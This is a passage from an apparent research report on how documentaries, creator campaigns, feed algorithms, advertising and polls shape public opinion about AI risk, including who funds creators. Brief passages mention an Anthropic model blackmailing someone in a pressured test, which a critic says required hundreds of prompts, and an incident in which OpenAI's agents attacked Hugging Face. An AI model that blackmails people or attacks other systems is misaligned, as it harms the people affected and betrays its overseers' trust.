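The low value for the survey effect is close to the effect of a presidential advertisement, the middle value is at the top of Argyle and colleagues' range, and the high value matches the effect of the tuition videos. The shares for ordinary viewing are the lowest, median and highest answers from Chen and colleagues' experts. The persistence figures are guesses based on the results at five weeks and ten months, and the number of people per view is also a guess.

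At three months, the video would have cost about $3,600 per additional supporter under the low assumptions, $18 under the middle ones and 50 cents under the high ones. The middle figure would be a good price for a campaign, but it represents only 8,700 additional supporters. If half of them were American, there would be about ten in each congressional district.

The high estimate is almost 7,000 times the low one. Both are unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The largest source of uncertainty is how much of a survey effect remains in ordinary viewing. With everything else at its middle value, raising that share from 1% to 60% raises the result from about 620 to 37,000 supporters.

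The experts' answers may also be wrong for documentaries, because the question was about advertisements that interrupt something else. People who choose a long video probably pay more attention, which would make 14% too low. But many may click because they already worry about AI, and a viewer who already supports licensing can't become an additional supporter.

The documentary and advertising are easier to compare on cost than on persuasion. Under the middle assumption about repeat viewing, the documentary cost about 2.6 cents per person reached, roughly half the 5 cents that campaigns pay to show one advertisement once. If both changed the same share of viewers' minds, the documentary would be more cost-effective. It also held people's attention for an average of more than nine minutes. A group that paid $160,000 for a video with only 500,000 views would pay about 46 cents per person, so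 the video would have to be at least nine times as persuasive as an advertisement to be as cost-effective.

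## Field experiments on creators and feeds

Someone who subscribes to a YouTube channel may see the same presenter dozens of times a year, and an experiment that shows people one video can't measure the effect of that repeated exposure. Two field experiments come closer. In one, researchers paid young Americans to keep up with unfamiliar creators for four months. In the other, researchers changed how X (formerly Twitter) chose the posts people saw. Both experiments concerned politics, so applying their results to AI risk takes some guesswork.

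### Paying people to watch

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The experiment ran from August to December 2024, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers recommended five new creators to most participants and randomly chose which kind each person would get.

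| | Mainly political | Mainly apolitical | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual content | News and progressive commentary, often partisan | Food, fashion, art, humour | Comedy, travel, animals |
| Share of videos about politics or policy | 77% | 20% | 10% |
| Videos per creator during the study | 192 | 118 | 120 |
| Median length | 88 seconds | 53 seconds | 59 seconds |

The mainly apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten nonpartisan videos a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. The creators chose the issues and used their own style, and the Initiative checked the facts. The messages still leaned left, for example when creators blamed corporate power for high prices.

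Each kind had a pool of 20 creators, and an algorithm picked the five that a participant would probably enjoy most. A control group received no recommendations. Every two weeks, another group received an email and text message newsletter summarising the issues that the Initiative's fellows were covering.

The researchers also randomised payment. Within each creator group, a third of participants received only the recommendations. Another third could earn $1 for each creator they followed. The rest could take nine quizzes, one every two weeks, and earn $20 each time they correctly answered at least four of five questions about their creators' videos. The questions covered only non-political details, so the quizzes themselves didn't teach politics. Participants in this last group earned the $20 63% of the time, or about $113 each.

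People who took the quizzes watched around 70 videos by their five creators and were about 40 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer later, unpaid questions about the videos correctly. Recommendations without quizzes raised viewing only about 30% as much, whether or not the researchers also paid people to follow the creators. Chmel and colleagues therefore based their main results on the quiz groups, which started with roughly 360 people each.

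However, participants watched 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open. Some were probably studying to earn $20 rather than watching because they looked forward to the videos.

### Political knowledge

In late October and again in January, participants answered three questions about recent political news, such as which state Tim Walz governed. The Initiative's videos didn't cover the answers. The table shows the control group's scores and how many percentage points higher the other groups scored.

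| Group | October | January |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 43% correct | 57% correct |
| Mainly political creators | +19 | +14 |
| Mainly apolitical creators | +10 | +8 |
| Non-political creators | +5 | +6 |
| Newsletter | +4 | +3 |

A 19-point rise is large and hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, because people can't guess facts they don't know. Even viewers of the non-political creators learned something. They spent more time on social media, partly instead of watching television, and may have come across political news there.

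### Policy views and a comparison group that moved

The results for policy views are much less clear. Chmel and colleagues combined participants' opinions on climate, democracy, the economy and health into one index, on which higher scores are more liberal. These are the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Mainly political creators | Mainly apolitical creators |
|---|---|---|
| October, against the control group | +0.03, not significant | +0.05, not significant |
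| October, against non-political creators | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| January, against the control group | +0.05, not significant | +0.03, not significant |
| January, against non-political creators | 0.00 | −0.01, not significant |

The abstract reports that progressive creators made people's policy positions more liberal around the election. That is true only in comparison with people who followed non-political creators, and those people became about 0.10 standard deviations more conservative. Their shift accounts for about two thirds of the 0.15 gap between them and the mainly apolitical creators' viewers, and the rest comes from the latter group moving left.

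A plausible explanation from Chmel and colleagues is that spending more time on social media may have shifted participants to the right, because they leaned left and the political content they saw on YouTube was evenly balanced. If so, progressive creators had to offset this shift before they could move participants to the left, and the control group, which didn't spend the extra time, is the wrong comparison.

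But the shift among the non-political creators' viewers only just reached the loosest common standard of statistical significance. If that shift was partly luck, it exaggerated both October gaps. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they test for an effect in only one direction. Once they adjusted for participants' characteristics, the gaps fell to 0.10 and 0.11, and neither would pass a two-tailed test at the usual 5% level. The comparisons with the control group, though, have margins of error of about 0.11, so they don't rule out a modest effect.

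The gaps had disappeared by January, even though the quizzes had continued until late December. This suggests that regular viewing is not enough to sustain a change of opinion.

Two less prominent results matter for AI campaigns. Neither kind of progressive creator had a detectable effect on views about climate change, the topic in the study that most resembles AI risk. The researchers also found no systematic change in which issues participants considered most important. But the creators covered many subjects. Only about 4% of the mainly apolitical creators' videos dealt with the politics of climate, or roughly three of the 70 that a typical participant watched. A campaign that used all its videos on one issue would be a stronger test.

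### Donations, votes and protests

The donation results are better evidence of persuasion than the policy index. In January, people who had followed either kind of progressive creator favoured liberal over conservative causes in their donations by about 10 percentage points more than either the control group or the non-political creators' viewers did. The result therefore doesn't depend on a shift in one comparison group.

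Participants also became more favourable towards the Democratic Party and Kamala Harris, especially compared with viewers of the non-political creators. People who followed mainly political creators were several points more likely to say they had voted for her. As with policy views, the effects on party preferences were stronger in October than in January.

Chmel and colleagues found that none of this affected voter registration, turnout or attendance at protests, even though some of the Initiative's videos urged people to register and vote. Turnout in 2024 was close to a record, which left less room for it to rise. Still, a campaign shouldn't assume that persuading viewers will be enough to get them to write to lawmakers.

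### Trust built by regular viewing

People can come to feel that they know a presenter who has never heard of them, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. A viewer starts watching a creator for her recipes, sees her kitchen and hears about her bad week, and after a few months thinks of her as something like a friend. When the creator explains why insulin is expensive, the viewer is inclined to believe her and doesn't look very hard for objections. It may help that the creator rarely discusses politics, because she doesn't seem to have an agenda.

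Chmel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence for this account. Participants rated the mainly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy than the other kinds. Persuasion was strongest among participants who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. Participants also kept watching both kinds of progressive creator after the payments stopped, which suggests that some participants had come to like these creators.

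Mainly apolitical creators needed little political content to influence policy views. If participants watched a typical mix, 70 videos from mainly apolitical creators would include about 14 on politics or policy, compared with about 54 from mainly political creators. The two groups of participants had statistically indistinguishable policy views, so each political video by a mainly apolitical creator seems to have influenced those views about four times as much as one by a mainly political creator.

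That ratio may have explanations other than trust. Each additional political video probably changes a viewer's mind less than the one before, so creators who make only a few will look more effective per video. The Initiative also helped its fellows with research and feedback, which may have made their videos better. Because the effects on policy views were so small and uncertain, "four times" mostly reflects the number of videos and is not a precise measurement of persuasion.

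The link between trust and persuasion is only a correlation, since the researchers randomly assigned creators, not trust. Someone who comes to agree with a creator may trust her more as a result. To test whether the messenger matters, the researchers included a newsletter that covered similar issues without a friendly presenter. Progressive creators generally had larger effects than the newsletter, but neither kind of creator did reliably better than it on the October policy index. A cleaner test would have the same creator deliver the same message to two randomly chosen groups, one that had watched her for months and one that had never seen her.

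The effect on real fans could be larger or smaller. Chmel and colleagues think they may have underestimated it, because people who choose a creator probably form a closer bond than people who are paid to watch. But they also cite a study by Kim and York, which found that when Instagram creators suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, their loyal followers became less engaged with them. Another study they cite, a month-long experiment with college students, found no change in attitudes.

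### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A creator can build trust only with people who keep seeing their videos, and the platform partly determines who does. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines this in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed selected and ordered by an algorithm, which included some posts from accounts they didn't follow.

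The researchers randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stick with it. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9, not significant |
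| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0, not significant |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8, not significant |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2, not significant |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

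The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. It also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. Some people who switched it on started following conservative activists, which also changed their chronological feeds. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common there than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

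Gauthier and colleagues think switching off the algorithm had no effect because long-time users had already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept following them. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed didn't change political attitudes. Researchers could easily have taken that result to mean algorithms don't matter.

Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers inferred that its effects last by comparing two groups of people who had initially chosen different feeds and may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The evidence on new follows among people who switched the algorithm on comes from only 556 users.

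### Campaigns that depend on recommendations

About 96% of the views of AI in Context's first documentary came from within YouTube. If subscribing on YouTube works as following did on X, a few weeks of favourable recommendations could influence people long after those recommendations stop, provided that viewers subscribe. About 2% of the documentary's views led to a new subscription, so to reach most of the other viewers again, the channel needs YouTube to recommend it again.

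Even people who subscribe to a creator may see few of the creator's videos. X's chronological feed showed posts from accounts people followed, but YouTube, TikTok and Instagram choose which videos to show their users. In the creator experiment, 69% of the people offered $1 per follow proved they had followed all five creators, yet they watched far less than people who took quizzes. A campaign should therefore find out how many subscribers watch the next video before counting them as a regular audience.

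The creator experiment offers little evidence that watching a short clip about AI leads platforms to recommend more on the subject. Participants who shared their YouTube histories didn't watch a higher share of political videos by other creators, even after following progressive creators for months. But the assigned videos were a small part of what they watched, and YouTube might respond more strongly to an interest in a narrow subject such as AI.

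The lasting effects of recommendations can also work against campaigners. An algorithm that favoured cheerful videos about AI could lead people to follow enthusiasts, and they might keep following them even after the algorithm changed. Neither experiment measured which AI-related accounts people followed.

### One viral video or months with a familiar creator

If participants watched a typical mix of videos to the end, the mainly apolitical creators' viewers saw about 12 minutes of political material in four months (14 videos × 53 seconds). The average view of the AI in Context documentary was similar in length, at 9.4 minutes, but it was a single sitting with a presenter most viewers didn't know. The creators' viewers saw the material in small pieces from someone who was becoming familiar. Neither experiment compared these two ways of delivering the same amount of material, so it is a guess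 that spreading it out works better.

Existing AI campaigns differ from the experiment. *SciShow*'s viewers may have trusted the programme for years, but ControlAI sponsored only one episode. The Frame Fellowship's creators post mostly about AI, so they more closely resemble the experiment's mainly political creators. To copy the mainly apolitical creators, a campaign would ask a cook or comedian to make about ten videos on AI over a year and otherwise post as usual. It might also need to tell viewers about the arrangement.

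Mainly political creators taught their viewers about twice as much as mostly apolitical ones, so a campaign that wants people to understand alignment probably needs creators who discuss AI often. If the aim is to change policy views, an occasional video from someone who usually talks about other things may work just as well.

AI risk could be a harder subject for these creators. A food presenter can move easily from a recipe to grocery prices, but a sudden warning about human extinction might seem bizarre. Viewers may also trust her judgement about people and prices but not her assessment of a technical claim. In 53 seconds, she can say that companies should test their systems, but she would struggle to explain why a superintelligence might pursue goals nobody gave it.

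In other respects, beliefs about AI may be easier to change, because AI is a newer and less partisan issue, whereas the creators in the experiment were competing with a presidential campaign. The experiment can't show how much these differences matter, because it covered only progressive creators in one country during one election.

The quizzes are the biggest obstacle to applying these results directly, because a campaign can't pay millions of viewers $113 each to keep watching. The quiz groups give a rough idea of what happens to people who become regular viewers. The groups without quizzes, which watched about a third as much, are a better guide for a campaign that only introduces people to new creators.

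## Documentaries, advertising campaigns and national opinion

Researchers can rarely control who sees a film or a television advertisement, so they have to find a comparison group afterwards, such as people who live far from a cinema or people who answered the same question a year earlier. A few of these comparisons come close to an experiment, but most national polls don't, because too many other events between polls could also change people's opinions.

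### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons and conservatives both expected the film to change minds. The campaigners organised viewing parties and gave hundreds of interviews, while the conservatives warned of mass hysteria.

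The television film *The Day After* had little effect on people's policy views. For *Before and after The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening, so other news is very unlikely to have affected the comparison. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same. The only unexpected change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the nuclear freeze campaigners opposed.

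Overpeck's account suggests one reason, which is that a viewer could believe everything in the film and still conclude that Reagan was right. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and argued that the administration kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. AI companies could answer a frightening documentary in the same way, by saying that the danger is why careful companies must stay ahead. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had found as many as eight in ten people in favour.

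Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households about other outcomes two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found much larger changes. People thought about nuclear war more and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. This doesn't fit well with Witte's model, which predicts that frightened people who feel powerless will avoid the subject. But people were only reporting intentions, and Crossen and colleagues found no sign of a new antinuclear movement.

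Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity affected them too, which makes the film's effect hard to measure. If worry rose by 8 points among viewers and 6 among everyone else, comparing the groups would give an effect of 2 points. That would be about right if the 6-point rise came from other news, but it would miss most of the film's influence if the rise came from publicity about the film. There was plenty of other news that autumn, including the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner.

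The film may have had its greatest effect through Reagan, who watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with making the world safer, at least for a time. Overpeck finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still placed new missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on missile defence, which few freeze campaigners would have considered a success.

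### Asking cinema-goers about the climate

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* reached American cinemas in 2006. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) reports two studies of the film's effects, one with cinema-goers and one with students. Viewers knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their emissions. In the second study, this willingness didn't necessarily lead to action a month later.

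People who buy a ticket to a climate documentary tend to care about the climate already. Howell surveyed British viewers of another climate film in three stages and found that they were far more concerned and better informed than the general public. The film increased their concern, their motivation to act and their sense that they could make a difference, but these effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Some viewers reported changing their behaviour, though.

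Surveys of cinema-goers therefore share the Harvard study's problems with self-selection and demand effects.

### Carbon offsets near and far from a cinema

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, used sales records instead of questionnaires to study the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth*. The records covered 12,902 carbon offsets sold by the nonprofit Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008. A carbon offset is a payment towards a project, such as planting trees, that makes up for some of the buyer's emissions. Each record included the buyer's zip code, and the film's distributor told Jacobsen which zip codes had cinemas showing the film. He compared offset purchases within 10 miles of those zip codes with purchases farther away.

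Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With Jacobsen's figures, it works as follows:

1. In ordinary months, people in the nearer areas bought about 7.4 offsets for every one bought farther away, largely because many more people lived there.
2. In June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its money, that ratio rose by about 50%, to roughly 11.
3. People in the nearer areas bought 544 offsets in those two months. At the ordinary ratio they would have bought about 362, so Jacobsen attributes the other 182 to the film.

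This comparison of sales is stronger evidence than a survey of cinema-goers. If a heatwave had made the whole country think about the climate that summer, sales would have risen in both sets of areas and the ratio would have stayed about the same. The buyers also spent real money and had no researcher to please. The sales records covered every Carbonfund customer in an area, whether or not they had seen the film, so Jacobsen didn't have to rely on people who agreed to answer questions.

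The method assumes that sales in the two sets of areas would have changed in the same proportion without the film. Distributors don't choose cinemas at random, and this film played more in liberal areas. But the two sets of areas followed similar trends before the film opened and after it left, and the estimated effect shrank with distance up to about 15 miles. For something else to explain the difference, it would have had to affect only the nearer areas and only in those two months.

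The effect was short-lived. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered a year, so people who had kept up the habit would have bought another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Some buyers may have forgotten, because Carbonfund didn't remind them when the year was up.

The increase was also small. The 182 offsets were worth about $16,150, while the film took about $22.5 million at American cinemas in four months. Jacobsen calculates that if other sellers had the same increase, the extra offsets would have cancelled the emissions from running about 5,500 homes for a year.

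Jacobsen chose offsets partly because concern about the climate is one of the main reasons people buy them. Electricity use depends on many other things. If 2% of an area's residents saw the film and each cut their use by 10%, the area's total would fall by only 0.2%, too little to detect. For AI risk, letters to lawmakers are probably the closest equivalent to offsets, since few people write to a lawmaker about AI unless they are worried about it.

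Documentaries about public issues often lose their influence over time, according to The Conversation's *The truth about inconvenient truths*. It names *Blackfish*, about captive orcas at parks such as SeaWorld, as an exception. Its viewers could respond simply by not visiting a park.

### A documentary for people who don't follow AI

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his son would live in. He and Charlie Tyrell interviewed more than 30 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

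The first interviewees describe the worst outcomes, including extinction. A second group promises medical breakthroughs and lives without drudgery. Roher then argues that these dangers and benefits are connected, since a system that could help cure cancer might also help someone make a biological weapon. He ends up between the two camps and believes that the danger is real but that the public can still influence what happens. The film closes with five things viewers can do, according to Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review*.

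The documentary *The AI Doc* earned $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and about $1.27 million in total, according to The Numbers. At an assumed $13 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people, or about one American adult in 2,700. Even if all of them had changed their minds, a national poll would have moved by about 0.04 percentage points.

Many more people may have seen the film at home. It reached streaming services on 14 April, according to Rotten Tomatoes, and Netflix by mid-September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says "hundreds of millions of people" can now see it. This figure counts people with access rather than actual viewers. The centre also has an interest in the film because its co-founders appear in it.

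The only recorded action by viewers is signing up for a newsletter on the film's website. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* reported 6,948 sign-ups in early April. That would be a high rate, about 7% of the estimated cinema audience, but people could also sign up without seeing the film.

None of these figures measures what viewers believed before or after watching the film. A researcher could copy Jacobsen's design by comparing letters to lawmakers from areas near the 786 cinemas with letters from areas farther away. But people everywhere could stream the film 18 days after it opened in cinemas, and so few tickets were sold that only a very large effect would show up. Randomly assigning a few thousand people to watch either this film or another documentary would work better.

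### The charge of false balance

Reviewers disagreed about whether Roher's middle position was a strength. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026) called the film a must-see and said its refusal to take sides reflected real uncertainty. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* described it as suited to people who occasionally use ChatGPT but don't know why it is controversial, though it called for more from critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher. The Los Angeles Times, quoted by Slashdot, accused Roher of treating viewers like children.

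Mashable's critic guessed that viewers would probably feel less helpless, though they might feel no better about humanity's chances. If that guess is right, the film had the opposite effect to *The Day After*, which left people feeling less able to act.

The harshest review is Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. Weiss-Blatt says Roher does this by putting Eliezer Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She also thinks viewers should have heard about Yudkowsky's more extreme proposals, such as being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

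She makes a good case that viewers needed to know more about the speakers. The film presents Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology as between the two camps, but his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging on existential risk. Her broader charge is weaker. Most AI experts doubt that the danger is imminent, but their doubt isn't overwhelming evidence that future systems will be safe, and calling Yudkowsky an author of Harry Potter fan fiction doesn't rebut his arguments.

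Weiss-Blatt also disputes three specific claims:

- **Blackmail.** An interviewee says that Anthropic's AI model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure to get that result. This is her most useful correction, because a viewer would otherwise imagine something much more spontaneous.
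- **Sandwiches.** Connor Leahy of ControlAI says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists many laws that already cover AI, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination. But sandwich shops have to obey those laws too, so the list doesn't settle which is regulated more.
- **Water.** The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, compared with 29 billion for the county's golf courses. That is good evidence about one dry county, though a shortage could still occur somewhere else.

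Only the blackmail claim directly concerns whether people could lose control of AI. A viewer who later learns about the prompts may doubt the rest of the film, including its accurate parts.

### Five states that could be compared with the rest

The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says the institute could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The local news site Cardinal & Pine reports that $1.2 million was for television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina. At 5 cents per showing, the rate Chen and colleagues used for advertising near an election, $1.2 million would buy about 24 million showings, or nearly three for each adult in the state.

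The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters and parents with their children. Their message is that tools have never replaced the people who held them. In his interview with Cardinal & Pine, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called for outside testing of AI systems before release, like the testing governments require for medicines. A fair evaluation would therefore measure beliefs about testing laws and AI replacing people, as well as extinction.

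Because the campaign began in only five states, researchers could use Jacobsen's method to compare the change in support for mandatory testing there with the change in similar states without the advertisements.

The institute didn't choose the states at random, which makes the effect harder to measure. Hardin says several were considering new AI laws, so residents may have heard more about the subject anyway, and groups opposed to regulation were also spending money on the 2026 elections. Sample size is also a problem. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys (before and after, in both sets of states), the margin of error for the estimated effect would be about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 4,000 people per survey, and experiments on political advertising suggest the real effect may be smaller than 3 points.

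Television markets that cross state lines offer a better comparison. Stations in Omaha, Nebraska, also serve part of western Iowa. If the institute bought time on them, some Nebraskans saw the advertisements without living through Iowa's debate about AI laws. Researchers could compare them with Nebraskans in other television markets. Randomly choosing which markets get the advertisements first would be better still, and it would add nothing to the cost of airtime.

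Hardin's launch statement gives the budget, the states and the message, but no target for changing opinion and no plan to measure any change. The institute ran a national poll ten days after the launch, but it can't be used to evaluate the campaign because there are no earlier results to compare it with and it doesn't separate the five states from the others.

### What the polls asked

The best evidence on national opinion comes from polls that repeat a question in the same words. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and repeated several questions from April 2025.

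| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

The margin of error in 2026 was 3.3 points. If it was similar in 2025, chance could explain the rise in the last row but not the larger rises. In March 2026, 80% of people were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

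These questions are about everyday harms. The Existential Risk Observatory's much smaller surveys about extinction also show a steep rise in the share of Americans who name AI as a likely cause, which reached 34% in 2026.

The poll the Future of Life Institute ran after its launch needs careful reading because each option combined several positions. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for the harm they cause. Another 10% preferred a vision in which AI moves fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Someone who cared only about children's safety would have had to choose the first, even if they disliked the rest of it. A pollster working for an AI company could probably have got a closer result by adding cures for cancer to the second.

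The same poll found that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely, while 9% disagreed. Respondents rated this statement without being offered an alternative. When the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, offered voters several options, they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. Both results can be accurate, since people may accept a ban when a pollster proposes one and still prefer something milder.

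### Crediting a film with a change in the polls

Pollsters also had trouble explaining a rise in concern in 2006. Jacobsen cites a Pew survey in which the share of Americans who said humans were causing global warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July, while *An Inconvenient Truth* was in cinemas. But Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reported that 61% blamed human activity in March 2007, the same share as in 2003. The two pollsters asked different questions, and any jump that summer could have faded by March.

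Gallup found that the share of people worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 36% to 41% in the year Gore's film came out. But it had already risen by 10 points in the previous two years, a period that included Hurricane Katrina. Years before the film, it had also risen from 24% to 40% between 1997 and 2000, during the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty.

For AI, the order of events rules out some explanations:

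| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In Quinnipiac's earlier poll, 44% expect more harm than good |
| August 2025 | News of Adam Raine's suicide after conversations with a chatbot |
| December 2025 | AI in Context's first documentary has reached 8.9 million views |
| 9 February 2026 | Protect What's Human begins in five states |
| 19–23 March 2026 | In Quinnipiac's new poll, 55% expect more harm than good |
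| 27 March 2026 | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | *The AI Doc* is on Netflix |

*The AI Doc* can't have caused much of the rise that Quinnipiac found, because the interviews ended four days before the film opened. The advertisements can't explain much of it either. Only about 9% of Americans live in the five states, so even a 10-point effect there would have raised the national figure by less than 1 point.

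Online videos had more time to change opinion, but an 11-point rise represents about 29 million American adults. The most optimistic estimate for AI in Context's first documentary was about 625,000 new supporters of licensing, and not all of them would be American. It would take dozens of equally successful videos to account for the rise, although this comparison is rough because licensing and everyday harm are different questions. Videos may also have influenced people who never watched them, through news coverage and conversation, as the publicity for *The Day After* seems to have done.

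Worries about work are a more obvious possible explanation. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, more than any other answer in the table, and reached 81% among the youngest adults. Cardinal & Pine notes that some companies were laying off workers while spending more on AI. People were also using AI more, and some may have come to dislike it through experience. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

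Polls from the second half of 2026 will be even harder to interpret. AI executives have now added their own warnings about catastrophe, and campaigners can point to a real incident, the Hugging Face attack, which horrified many people in Engagious' focus groups. If concern rises again this autumn, the overall percentage will combine Netflix viewers, newspaper readers and people worried about their jobs, so it will be hard to tell what caused the rise.

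Pollsters could better judge whether a video changed people's beliefs by asking about an idea that viewers are unlikely to hear elsewhere. For example, many AI risk videos explain that engineers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line. If more people knew this soon after a popular video came out, while fears about jobs stayed the same, the video would be a much more likely cause than the news.

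## Who pays creators and what viewers are told

Groups on both sides of the AI debate pay creators, often through a grant or a marketing agency that viewers aren't told about. Groups that warn about AI have generally been more open about their programmes than the industry has been about its campaigns, but someone who sees only the video won't see a funding page on a nonprofit's website.

### Grants, sponsorships and free housing

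ControlAI pays established creators for individual videos, such as the *SciShow* episode. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI safety groups have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator gives grants for projects such as a YouTube series, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter or a podcast. The institute especially wants creators who will keep discussing AI safety in their regular output. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would average $40,000 per project. In May it also published a $250,000 grant, the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

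The Frame Fellowship pays for creators' time instead of particular videos. Its founder writes in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that he started it with Austin Chen, co-author of the cost comparison of AI safety channels, and chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for early 2026. According to the programme's listing, *The Frame Fellowship*, fellows would receive flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. One fellow still asked donors on Manifund to cover travel and living costs. The appeal lists Manifund, the San Francisco venue Mox and a group called Explainable as presenters of the fellowship, and ControlAI as a partner.

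These funders describe the work differently to different audiences. A 2025 plan by Mox for a similar fellowship called it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" because a dollar bought about 120 minutes of viewing. *Meet the Fellows*, which announced Frame's second group, describes credible communicators who educate people. The first description treats viewers' attention as something to buy cheaply, although a funder could want that and still sincerely want to educate people.

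### Five thousand dollars a video

The best-documented campaign on the industry side is by Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The reporter Taylor Lorenz described the campaign in WIRED in spring 2026. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprinted much of her article in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

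Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed that they had received similar invitations. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video, and an SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain why beating China mattered.

The client also supplied sample lines. In one, a parent says she has "just learned" that China might get her children's data and take American jobs. It ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" A creator who used it would be repeating the client's argument while pretending to have just discovered it.

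In an earlier, gentler phase, Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said that AI helped her stay organised and that it was important to keep building it in the US. Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements without saying who the advertiser was, and neither replied to WIRED. Some other creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

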